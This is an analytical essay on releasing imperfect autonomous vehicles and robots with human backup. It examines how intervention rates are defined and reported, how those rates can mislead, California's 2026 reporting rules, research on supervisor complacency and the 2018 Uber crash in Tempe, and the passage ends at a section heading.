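# Deploying imperfect autonomous systems with human backup: intervention rates and whether they fall

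## The strategy and the argument for it

Some autonomous systems go into service while they still fail on rare cases. People handle those cases, and the operator expects to need fewer people as the system improves. *Fleet response* (2024), a blog post by Alphabet's self-driving company Waymo, gives an example. A driverless taxi reaches roadworks where the cones are arranged unusually, and its software cannot determine which lane is closed. The software sends a question to a remote employee, who looks at live video from the car and a 3D picture of what its sensors have detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and replies that, for example, the left lane is closed. The car then drives on. The software stays in control throughout, because it keeps processing the scene while it waits for the answer and can discard that answer if the road has since changed.

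The reply about the cones is an intervention, meaning any action by a person that changes, confirms or replaces what an autonomous system was about to do. The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by exposure, the amount of operation in which an intervention could have occurred, measured in miles, hours, tasks or actions. A fleet that drives 10,000 miles and needs 20 interventions has a rate of 2 per 1,000 miles. Companies that use this strategy are betting that the rate will fall. Waymo writes that its system "needs less help" as it improves, though it promises in the same post that a person will remain available.

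The usual reason given for deploying before the intervention rate is close to zero is the long tail, the many situations that are each very rare but together cause a substantial share of failures. One of Google's test cars, for example, met a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck with a broom. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper in favour of sharing self-driving data with the public, cites her as a case that no plausible simulation would have contained. It concludes that developers have to test on public streets, "with some risk to those in their path".

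### Who provides the cover

In the oldest arrangement, a safety driver sits in the vehicle, watches it drive and takes over when needed. California's test rules call an exit from autonomous driving a disengagement if it happens because of a technical failure or a safety concern. A safety driver can in principle catch any mistake, including one the software has not detected, but in practice people look away. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) recounts how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her but failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and the distracted safety driver did not brake in time.

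Waymo's cone question is an example of a second arrangement, remote assistance, in which a person at a distance sends advice or confirmation to a vehicle or robot that continues to control itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 such people are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and that they respond to requests rather than watch the cars continuously. Driverless trucks work in much the same way. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US Senator Edward Markey that if nobody answers one of Aurora's trucks, it should still carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the person at a distance instead controls the movement directly. Tesla told Markey that its staff may do this with a robotaxi as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph.

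In the third arrangement, the customer takes over. Tesla owners do this when they use Autopilot or Full Self-Driving in their own cars, and Millar and Heppner point out that they get no formal training for it. Plus One Robotics, a warehouse-robot firm, gives a lower-stakes example in which the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner acts as the human backup when hair jams its brushes.

A robot vacuum that needs help has already stopped by the time its owner arrives, while a Tesla is still moving when its driver has to take over. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) turns this difference into a definition. A semi-autonomous system can operate alone under some conditions but may need a person to reach its goal. It is "strong" if its planning takes human help into account and it always maintains a safe state until that help comes, even when the help is late or mistaken. NASA's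 Curiosity rover, for example, has a safe mode in which it waits for engineers on Earth to assess the problem. Stopping is not always safe for a car, however. After a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car making a U-turn stopped sideways across the road and blocked an ambulance, as *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) describes from a bystander's video.

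### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument for releasing an imperfect system with human backup looks like this:

1. Failures that need a person are rare, and the machine or a person notices them in time.
2. The person corrects them.
3. A small enough staff can do this, even at peak demand.
4. Each intervention yields data that lowers the future rate.
5. A falling rate is good evidence that the operator can reduce human cover.

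Silent failures threaten the opening premise, because a system that does not detect its own error will not request help. A safety driver might still notice the error, but a remote assistant who only answers requests will not, so replacing the driver with a remote assistant saves wages but removes this protection. Noticing an error is also not enough if the person's response is wrong or arrives after the crash, so the argument needs a separate premise about correction.

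Whether the staff is small enough depends on the supervision ratio, which is the number of machines in service per person on duty to help them. Waymo's figures imply at most about 43 cars per person, or fewer if part of the fleet is parked. This average is reassuring only if the cars do not all need help at once, as they could in a power cut.

The fourth premise is about reliability growth, a fall in the failure rate per unit of exposure as engineers find and repair faults. The fifth bases a decision on that fall. Operators usually carry out the decision through a staged rollout, in which each step either removes some human cover or widens the operating conditions (the places, roads, weather and tasks for which the system is approved). The inference is risky because interventions also become rarer if the people watching grow inattentive, or if the software becomes more confident without becoming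 more accurate.

One can accept only half of this argument. If people catch the failures cheaply but their corrections teach the system very little, the operator has a service with a permanent staff. That may be a perfectly good business, but the operator can no longer expect to need fewer people. That expectation also distinguishes the strategy from permanent human oversight, in which the person is part of the finished design, perhaps because someone has to be accountable or because some decisions call for human judgement. Airliners have autopilots, for example, but airlines intend to keep the pilots. A low intervention rate is the main reason to remove the person under the strategy described here, but it is no reason to do so under permanent oversight.

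### Who makes the argument

The plainest recent statement of the argument comes from Motional, a robotaxi company. In February 2026 Markey asked self-driving firms how they use remote staff, and Samuel Wempe replied for Motional on 3 March. He wrote that path plans reviewed by staff can serve as reliable training material, which is "intended to reduce the need for assistance over time". As evidence, he reported that the share of remote interactions involving unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026.

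That is a change in the mix of interactions, and it is compatible with very different changes in the rate. Suppose a fleet needed 100 interactions per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them for static obstacles. If the other 10 stayed the same, a 6% share for static obstacles means the total fell to about 11. If the other interactions grew to 94, the share is also 6%, but the total is still 100. Motional does not disclose which is closer to the truth. It also credits the change to better lane-change and avoidance capabilities, so the interactions may have helped mainly by showing engineers where to work, and less as training data.

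Waymo told the same senator that improvements to its system have "materially reduced" requests per mile and that staffing levels will change accordingly, but it withheld the figures as trade secrets. Markey received replies from seven companies in February and March 2026 (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox), and none gave a number of requests per mile or per trip.

Academic roboticists make the same argument more formally. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, want to use robot-learning models "while embracing their imperfections". In their framework, Sirius, a person watches a robot handle objects and takes over when it is about to fail, and the recordings go into the next round of training. They aim to make the robot's own behaviour as good as possible and to minimise the expected fraction of time steps in which the person has control,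 which amounts to an intervention rate. This rate doesn't count the time spent watching. The operator in Sirius monitors the robot continuously, so the rate could fall almost to zero while one person still stood beside one robot all day.

Plus One Robotics takes a different view of where this leads. Its remote staff help parcel-sorting robots that cannot work out what to pick. In *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation*, the firm responds to the complaint that the human is "a crutch for underperforming machine learning models". It concedes that this is sometimes accurate. But many stoppages have several causes at once, and some have nothing to do with learning, such as a worn suction cup that an experienced operator spots immediately. Other cases are too rare to learn in the time available. A robot may run for days before it meets a long roll of paper tangled up with the parcels. The parcels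 also keep changing. Packaging gets bigger and more colourful before the holidays, and the software update that copes with it always comes some time after the first new box, so people handle the new boxes until then.

This is a good defence of human backup, but I think it is awkward for anyone who hopes to phase that backup out, because new objects will keep causing new lags. Plus One logs corrections as data for improvement, but it expects to need people for the foreseeable future. Across 60 robots at five customers, its staff intervened on 3.8 million of 250 million picks, about 15 per 1,000. The firm's cost argument is harder to follow. It estimates that 300,000 interventions in one warehouse would cost $15 million if local workers walked to the robot and $750,000 if remote staff handled them, a saving of $47.50 each. At that rate, 3.8 million interventions would have saved about $180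 million, yet the firm reports saving these customers nearly $5 million in 2023.

### The cost of waiting

For cars there is also an ethical argument, much more ambitious, that waiting until they are nearly perfect could lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared how many people would die if regulators allowed self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any condition they explored. At best the totals were comparable, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

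RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two of their 500 scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of miles driven by such cars | after 40 years | after 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

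Most of the gap of 520,000 lives between these two scenarios seems to come from a twenty-year head start in sales, although people often cite the result as if it depended on cars learning from the road. The late cars become nearly perfect only five years after the early ones, without any customers to learn from. Learning matters more to the general conclusion. Kalra and Groves allow that waiting might lose no lives if safety improved quickly without widespread deployment, but they find this implausible.

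The argument assumes that the cars are already safer than people at release, that they keep improving, that customers buy them, and that no early crash sets off a backlash that stops the industry. RAND's own article raises the last point, and adds that there was no accepted way to measure whether a car had passed the threshold. The pace of adoption and improvement is an input and not a finding, as Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, make clear. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative" in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017). (Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company; RAND disclosed this and stated that it had no influence on the work.)

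The evidence on the first assumption is now far better than in 2017, at least for one company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo itself counts 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles, a figure Loupia (2026) reports with a caution about the method in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Deaths remain harder to compare because, at the US average of one per 74 million miles, human drivers would have caused only three or four over that distance. The cars also had remote assistance available, so these results measure the car and its backup together.

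Doctors have since taken up the cause. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports on a letter asking states and cities to drop "unwarranted regulatory barriers". A neurosurgeon's New York Times essay compares the situation to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well. Schneier quotes the essay in *AI vs. Human Drivers* and thinks it reads like a Waymo advertisement.

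The comparison with medicine also leads to the main objection, which is that pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, have not agreed to take part. Millar and Heppner argue that public tests of dangerous machines need informed consent, that testers should leave existing safeguards in place (Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking in the car that killed Herzberg), and that companies should report harm more fully. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) likewise argues that a road user's exposure to risk should depend on vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe early deployment at elevated risk as shifting risk from future road users to present ones, who bear it so that later cars can be safer.

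The strength of this objection depends on how safe the car and its backup are on the day of release. Project Syndicate's *Self-Driving Cars and AI Ethics* sets out a version of the argument in which even cars less safe than human drivers belong on the streets now, because they will save lives in the long run. The objection seems to me very strong against that version, since the people at risk get nothing in return. If the cars already cause less harm than the drivers they replace, present bystanders also benefit on average, and the remaining dispute is about who bears the harm. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but every person it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept that, however many lives the fleet saved overall. Human backup complicates the matter further, because a good safety record with a person watching reflects the car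 and the person together, and bystanders face a new and partly untested risk each time the operator removes the person.

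## What counts as an intervention

The word "intervention" covers at least six kinds of event, some of which are much better evidence than others of how well the machine works. It applies both to a safety driver who grabs the wheel just before a crash and to a remote employee who clicks "yes" for a car waiting at roadworks. If a company reports fewer interventions than last year, that could mean fewer near-crashes, fewer clicks, or only a new way of counting.

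### Six events

In a takeover, a safety driver takes control of the car, either on their own judgement or because the car signals a fault. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised testing rules in April 2026, titled *Order to Adopt*, that require test drivers to watch the road, the vehicle and the software, and to be able to take over immediately. The companion rules for commercial deployment, also titled *Order to Adopt*, allow a less watchful "fallback-ready user", who sits in the driver's seat and must respond when the car requests help or has evidently failed.

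*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations that the 2026 rules replaced, limited disengagements to those caused by technical failures or safety concerns. Taking over to park for lunch did not count. Each company had to decide which takeovers had been necessary for safety, so two companies with identical cars and equally careful drivers could report different numbers.

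The California DMV's 2026 rules treat remote assistance and remote driving as separate jobs. The DMV originally planned to require individual permits for both. It kept the requirement only for remote drivers because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, assistants do not drive and may change employers often. In a physical retrieval, an employee, a tow truck or a police officer has to move the car because remote help was not enough.

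The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxis as a passenger service, added another category, the stoppage event, in its 2024 *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*. A stoppage event is a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. The definition depends on the car's situation rather than on anything a person did, and that situation can be hard to establish. Waymo (2026) told the commission that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that the help was necessary. The total may therefore include a car that waited two minutes in a congested merge.

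The two-minute threshold also makes the count depend on how quickly assistants respond. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, a stoppage event occurs if the assistant takes three minutes to answer, but not if the answer comes within seconds. A company could therefore reduce its stoppage events by hiring more assistants, without improving its software.

| Event | Who usually starts it | Urgency | What a count of zero shows |
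|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a safety driver | The driver, or the car if it detects a fault | Immediate | The driver saw no reason to act, or was not looking |
| Disengagement | The driver or the car; the company decides whether it qualifies | Immediate | The company judged no takeover reportable |
| Remote assistance session | The car | Seconds to minutes, often with the car stopped | The car was never uncertain enough to ask |
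| Remote driving | Staff, after the car gets stuck | Minutes, at low speed | Nobody needed to steer from a distance, or the operator does not allow it |
| Physical retrieval | Staff, or police and firefighters at the scene | Minutes to hours | Every stuck car eventually got away without a visit |
| Stoppage event | The car, by stopping | At least two minutes have already passed | The car kept moving, or help came quickly |

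Under any of these definitions, a count of zero doesn't prove that the car drove well. Zero remote assistance requests is probably the weakest evidence, because a perfect car and one that never recognizes when it needs help would both produce it. Zero interventions by an attentive safety driver is stronger evidence, because the driver can also step in when the car fails without detecting it.

### Cruise's figures

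Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows how different the figures from a single fleet can look. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, and that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the web forum Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. A spokesperson then told CNBC that a remote assistance session began roughly every 4 to 5 miles, and that Cruise had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

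Readers could conclude that the cars were nearly independent or that each one needed more than one human, depending on which number they saw first. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* described the cars as "not actually driving themselves, all the time". But in an email quoted in the same article, the spokesperson said that assistants gave the cars route information and did not control them.

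The figures of a session every 4.5 miles and help 3% of the time are compatible if the average session lasts about 49 seconds. This assumes the cars averaged 10 mph, a reasonable guess for city streets once waiting at lights is included. At that speed, they would take 27 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, and 3% of 27 minutes is about 49 seconds. At the extremes of Cruise's two ranges, the average session would last between 29 and 72 seconds.

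The staffing ratio is also consistent with cars receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. Twenty cars that each receive help 4% of the time would keep 0.8 of one assistant busy, and 15 cars at 2% would need 0.3. Cruise also told CNBC that staff answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds. That would be impossible if each assistant handled a separate group of 20 cars and was busy 80% of the time, so the assistants presumably shared the incoming requests.

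The figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle is consistent with one assistant per 15 to 20 cars because it counts employees, not people on duty. Filling one post day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so one assistant per 15 to 20 cars requires 0.2 to 0.3 employees per car. The other 1.2 or so must have done other jobs, probably including charging, cleaning, repairs and recovering stuck vehicles. These workers matter a great deal to the cost of the service, but their number is weak evidence of how well the cars drove.

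Vogt wrote that the cars resolved many sessions themselves "before the human even looks at things", because the software opened a session before it was certain that it needed help. Such a session is a request without an intervention, since no person changed, confirmed or replaced anything. Cruise did not publish the share of sessions resolved this way. If it was half, a session every 4.5 miles would mean a human intervention every 9 miles. Many of the remaining sessions were quick confirmations that it was OK to proceed. Those are interventions, but some of the cars would have proceeded correctly anyway, and a count of sessions cannot show how many.

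Vogt also said that 2 to 4% was already so low that reducing it further would save little money, and that human review was useful in some situations. This is a reason to doubt that intervention rates will keep falling, because an operator that finds help cheap and useful may leave the rate where it is, even if its engineers could lower it.

### How the rate can change when the machine does not

Cruise could have cut its session count by making its cars request help less readily. Suppose the software requests help whenever it estimates the chance of a mistake at more than 5%. If engineers raise the threshold to 10%, the number of requests drops even though the software drives no better. It now handles every case between 5% and 10% alone, including the ones it gets wrong.

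Safety drivers also have thresholds for taking over. A company that trains them to take over at the first sign of doubt will record more takeovers than one that tells them to wait, even if the software is identical. The DMV cites this as one reason for abandoning disengagement reports, saying it wants data that reflect performance problems "rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices".

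Easier routes lower the rate too. A car might need 10 interventions per 1,000 miles downtown and 1 per 1,000 in the suburbs. If it drives half its miles in each, its overall rate is 5.5 per 1,000. If the company cuts the downtown share to a tenth, the rate falls to 1.9, even though the car drives no better in either place.

An intervention rate also depends on its denominator. A car that needs help once every half hour has a rate of 200 per 1,000 miles at 10 mph, but only 33 per 1,000 miles at 60 mph. So a fleet that expands onto freeways can report a large improvement per mile and none per hour. Which miles are counted matters too. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), disengagement reports covered testing on the state's public roads but left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and everything under a commercial deployment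 permit. So when a company moved its most mature service from testing to deployment, its best miles were no longer counted.

Sometimes one human action replaces many, so the intervention rate falls much further than the system's dependence on people. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo introduced a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests about dark traffic lights. If a person marks the area, that one decision can replace hundreds of confirmations.

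Finally, companies have a reason to report a low intervention rate. The DMV stated that its disengagement reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but public figures for each company invite that comparison. A company can lower its rate by choosing quiet roads or classifying doubtful takeovers as routine. It can also encourage its drivers to hold back from taking over, which is worse because it lowers the rate by weakening the human backup.

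A falling intervention rate is good evidence of a better system only if the routes, the threshold for requesting help, the staff's instructions and the denominator stay the same, or if the operator publishes enough information to correct for any changes.

### Hazards that nobody interrupts

Even a perfectly consistent count would leave out dangerous behaviour that nobody stopped. Suppose a driverless car runs a red light on an empty street. The software does not detect the error, so it sends no request for help, and no remote assistant is watching. The error adds nothing to the intervention count or the crash count. If the car does this regularly, whether it kills someone depends on whether anyone happens to be crossing at the time.

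A crash may not show up in the intervention count either. On 2 October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard and detected a collision, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Missy Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems at George Mason University, told CNBC she wanted to know whether the car had notified a human and, if so, what that person had done. Cruise declined to say. If the car did not contact anyone, the crash would not have counted as an assistance session, even though it led California to withdraw Cruise's driverless permits.

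San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) and county transportation authority made a broader version of this complaint in joint comments to the CPUC. They argued that existing reports "leave large gaps" in what regulators and the public know about driverless cars. They added that the DMV and the CPUC had written their rules without anticipating the hazards that appeared on the streets once Cruise and Waymo started driverless operations in 2022.

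California has since begun to act on some of these hazards. A new rule penalises companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV also barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents.

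### California's new measures

The DMV has abolished the disengagement report, which companies had filed since 2014. It announced the final adoption of the replacement rules on 28 April 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Most of the new reporting duties started 120 days after the rules took effect, which means 26 August if they took effect on the day of adoption. The Teamsters union has sued the DMV over the provisions for driverless trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

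| Measure | What it covers | Does it require a person to step in? |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Yes |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a travel lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves or drives it | Yes |
| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 metres per second, with braking above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | No |
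| Mileage | Miles in autonomous mode, which supply the denominator | No |
| Crashes | The reports that companies file with the federal road safety agency | No |
| Traffic-violation notices | Notices that police issue to the company for its car's driving | No, but an officer has to learn of the violation |

The main reason the DMV gives is that disengagement reports offered no "meaningful safety insights", because they mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with real failures. Companies had made the same argument, collectively opposing an expansion of disengagement reporting and claiming that other measures were more directly connected to safety. The argument is a good one, even though the companies had an obvious interest in the outcome. The DMV also did more than reduce reporting, because it requires reports of hard braking, crashes and police notices, which can all reveal bad driving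 that no employee interrupted. The braking reports include a category for "no recognized object", which should identify cars that brake hard for no reason.

The DMV's description of the old rule does not match the regulation. The DMV says disengagement reporting covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode", but the regulation limited the term to failures and safety. If companies also reported routine takeovers, the problem was at least partly that they applied the definition inconsistently, and the new definition requires a similar judgement. It describes a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the software from driving reliably. If all the sensors and computers work, but the car misjudges a cyclist and the safety driver brakes, a strict reader might conclude that nothing malfunctioned. The takeover would then go unreported, even though it is a clear example of a silent failure.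 Companies must, however, report failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can no longer omit one because a simulation predicted no crash.

The rule also requires companies to report the time, place and cause of each system failure, but not who noticed it. A California bill from the 2023–24 session (text on LegiScan) would have required them to report whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated each disengagement. That information would help anyone considering removing the driver. If the car detected 95 of its last 100 failures itself, a remote assistant could have learned of nearly all of them, but if the driver had to spot half, a remote assistant would have missed those.

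Immobilisation reports are more detailed. They must state how long the car stood still, who or what moved it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on railway tracks. They also record whether several of the company's cars got stuck within 50 metres of each other. California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* lists interference by the public and loss of the network connection among the causes, so not every immobilisation reflects poor driving.

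The law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the CPUC's requirements continue alongside the DMV's. California therefore now has two official definitions of a stuck robotaxi. A car that blocks a lane for three minutes until a remote assistant's advice gets it moving counts only as a stoppage event, while one that a remote driver has to steer away after 90 seconds counts only as an immobilisation. Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppage events during the San Francisco power cut, but fewer than 64 could have qualified as immobilisations, because more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

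## Whether people notice and correct the failures in time

An intervention count includes only the failures that somebody caught. Safety also depends on the failures people miss, and people may miss a larger share of all failures as the machine improves.

### Fewer failures, less attention

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set three conditions for a credible claim that a safety driver makes road tests safe. The driver must be alert enough to respond in time and must handle the failure properly, and the car must fail in a way that a person can realistically supervise. They argue that failing less often does not by itself make a car easier to supervise, because safety drivers pay less attention when they have less to do.

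A test car is most dangerous when it fails too rarely to keep its safety driver alert but too often to drive alone. A driver stays alert if the car makes a mistake every few minutes, and a car that almost never makes one is nearly safe without a driver. As its software improves, a developer will therefore go through a period when it should supervise its safety drivers more strictly, even though the falling intervention rate suggests it can supervise them less.

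Harm per mile equals the machine's failure rate per mile times the chance that the person misses the failure, reacts too late, or reacts in the wrong way.

| Machine's failure rate | Share the person misses | Harms per 100,000 miles | Interventions per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 1% | 1 | 99 |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 20% | 2 | 8 |
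| 1 per 100,000 miles | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The car in the top row causes one harm per 100,000 miles. If its failure rate falls tenfold and the driver now misses 5% of failures, harm falls to one per 200,000 miles. If the driver misses 20%, harm rises to one per 50,000 miles. At 10%, harm stays the same, because the tenfold rise in the share of failures missed cancels the tenfold fall in failures.

The intervention rate does not reveal this danger. It falls about tenfold in the good case and about twelvefold in the more dangerous one, which therefore looks like the bigger improvement.

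In the bottom row, the car fails only once per 100,000 miles, so harm is no higher than it was at the start even if the driver is asleep. In this example, inattention can raise harm above its starting level only while the failure rate is between one per 1,000 and one per 100,000 miles. The calculation treats every missed failure as harmful, although a car that runs a red light usually hits nobody. If one missed failure in 50 hurts someone, all the harm figures are 50 times smaller, but the comparison between the rows is the same.

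Koopman and Osyk illustrated their argument with hypothetical curves, so experiments are needed to test whether real people lose attention quickly enough to cancel out the gains from better software.

### Experiments with people who supervise

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) says that better automation leads drivers to pay less attention to traffic and makes them less capable of resuming control. The idea is much older than self-driving cars and gets its usual name from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the fatal Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites evidence of such complacency in air traffic control, in aviation crashes and in a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh on monitoring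 a simulated industrial system. It also cites work from 1982 showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare events vigilance. Greenlee and colleagues tested this in driving by asking people to press a button whenever they saw a hazard during a 40-minute drive. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the experiment, people who supervised the automation did about as well overall as people who drove themselves. But the supervisors' performance declined more steeply as the drive went on, with more false alarms and more difficulty telling dangerous events from harmless ones.

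A test-track experiment in Sweden found a different problem: people can look straight at a hazard and still not act. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), 76 people each spent 30 minutes supervising a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. Then the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed either a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car, about 60 metres and three seconds ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

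Twenty-one of the 76 participants (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. All 76 had received instructions about the system's limitations, and 60 had received detailed classroom training. The car also reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too much. Thirty participants had to keep their hands on the wheel, but this made no difference to how they responded. Some of those who crashed never touched the wheel. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

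This is a serious problem for systems that check a driver's eyes and hands, since both can be in the right place while the driver waits for the car to act. The experiment shows that people can miss a large share of failures. It doesn't show that the share grows as failures become rarer, because every participant had the same reliable half hour before the hazard. The researchers also measured trust after the event, when people who had just hit a garbage bag had an obvious reason to say they had relied on the car.

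Misplaced trust cannot fully explain why people react late. Lee and colleagues told 48 drivers in a University of Leeds simulator that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazards. Each person made two drives by hand and two with the automation steering and controlling the speed. Each drive included six possible hazards, such as a pedestrian walking towards the kerb. Most drivers reacted before the situation became dangerous when they drove themselves, but they tended to react only after it had become dangerous when they supervised the automation. They reacted later even though they had no reason to trust the car and hazards came often enough to keep them interested. Lee and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers responded faster to undetected failures with their hands on the wheel, which conflicts with the Swedish result.

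*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* surveyed professional safety drivers in robotaxi tests and found that 43.8% felt bored and tired after an hour.

The newest studies of remote supervision mostly measure how people feel about the task. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people watch a simulated car or drone through four camera feeds while up to three other vehicles converged on it. Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher for the drone, where hazards could also come from above and below. A vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard improved their awareness ratings without adding to their workload. But such ratings follow people's confidence more closely than their accuracy, as the paper notes. The hazards also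 appeared about ten seconds into each trial, so participants had no time to get bored. In *FleetScape* (2026), pilots supervised simulated fleets of three sizes. They were most aware of the drones' status with the smallest fleet, which had five drones, and their average rating of mental workload rose from 4.17 with that fleet to 6.33 with the largest.

People catch some failures in time. Tesla owners interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described grabbing the wheel when the car nearly drove into a building, and avoiding an object on the road because a fiancé in the car pointed it out. These accounts show that supervision can work, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because they come from drivers who took over in time.

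Measuring how the share of missed failures changes with reliability would require varying the failure rate from once an hour to once a year, which is hardly practical in a laboratory. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, staged a failure in every automated drive and warned participants that the system might make mistakes. There is good evidence that attention declines under reliable automation, but these studies don't show whether a tenfold improvement in the software would raise the share of missed failures to 5% or to 20%.

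### The Uber crash in Tempe

The safety driver in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 had driven the same test route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times in total. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a driver-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards the phone by the centre console |
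| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver would now be likely to see her |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent, but delays braking for one second |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software classified Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle, alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It also could not anticipate pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because the software raised false alarms, and the delay gave the driver time to take over if the danger was real. The design therefore relied entirely on the driver in an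 emergency, but the driver was looking at a phone before the crash.

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. On the previous lap, the driver had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Uber crash, but it also blamed Uber for not checking on its drivers. Uber had cameras in its cars, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Around five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one, so the remaining driver had to log events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Uber had given this driver a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. A company that doesn't monitor its safety drivers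 cannot know what share of failures they would miss, even if it counts interventions carefully.

The car's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, might have been a better backup than the human operator. Volvo simulated how it would have responded to 20 versions of Herzberg's path. With ideal sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

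When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's automatic braking on and put a second person back in the car. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed cameras that raise an alert if the driver looks away for several seconds. These measures would very likely have prevented the Tempe crash, though the cameras would not have helped the people in Sweden who were already looking at the garbage bag.

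### When the software has to request help

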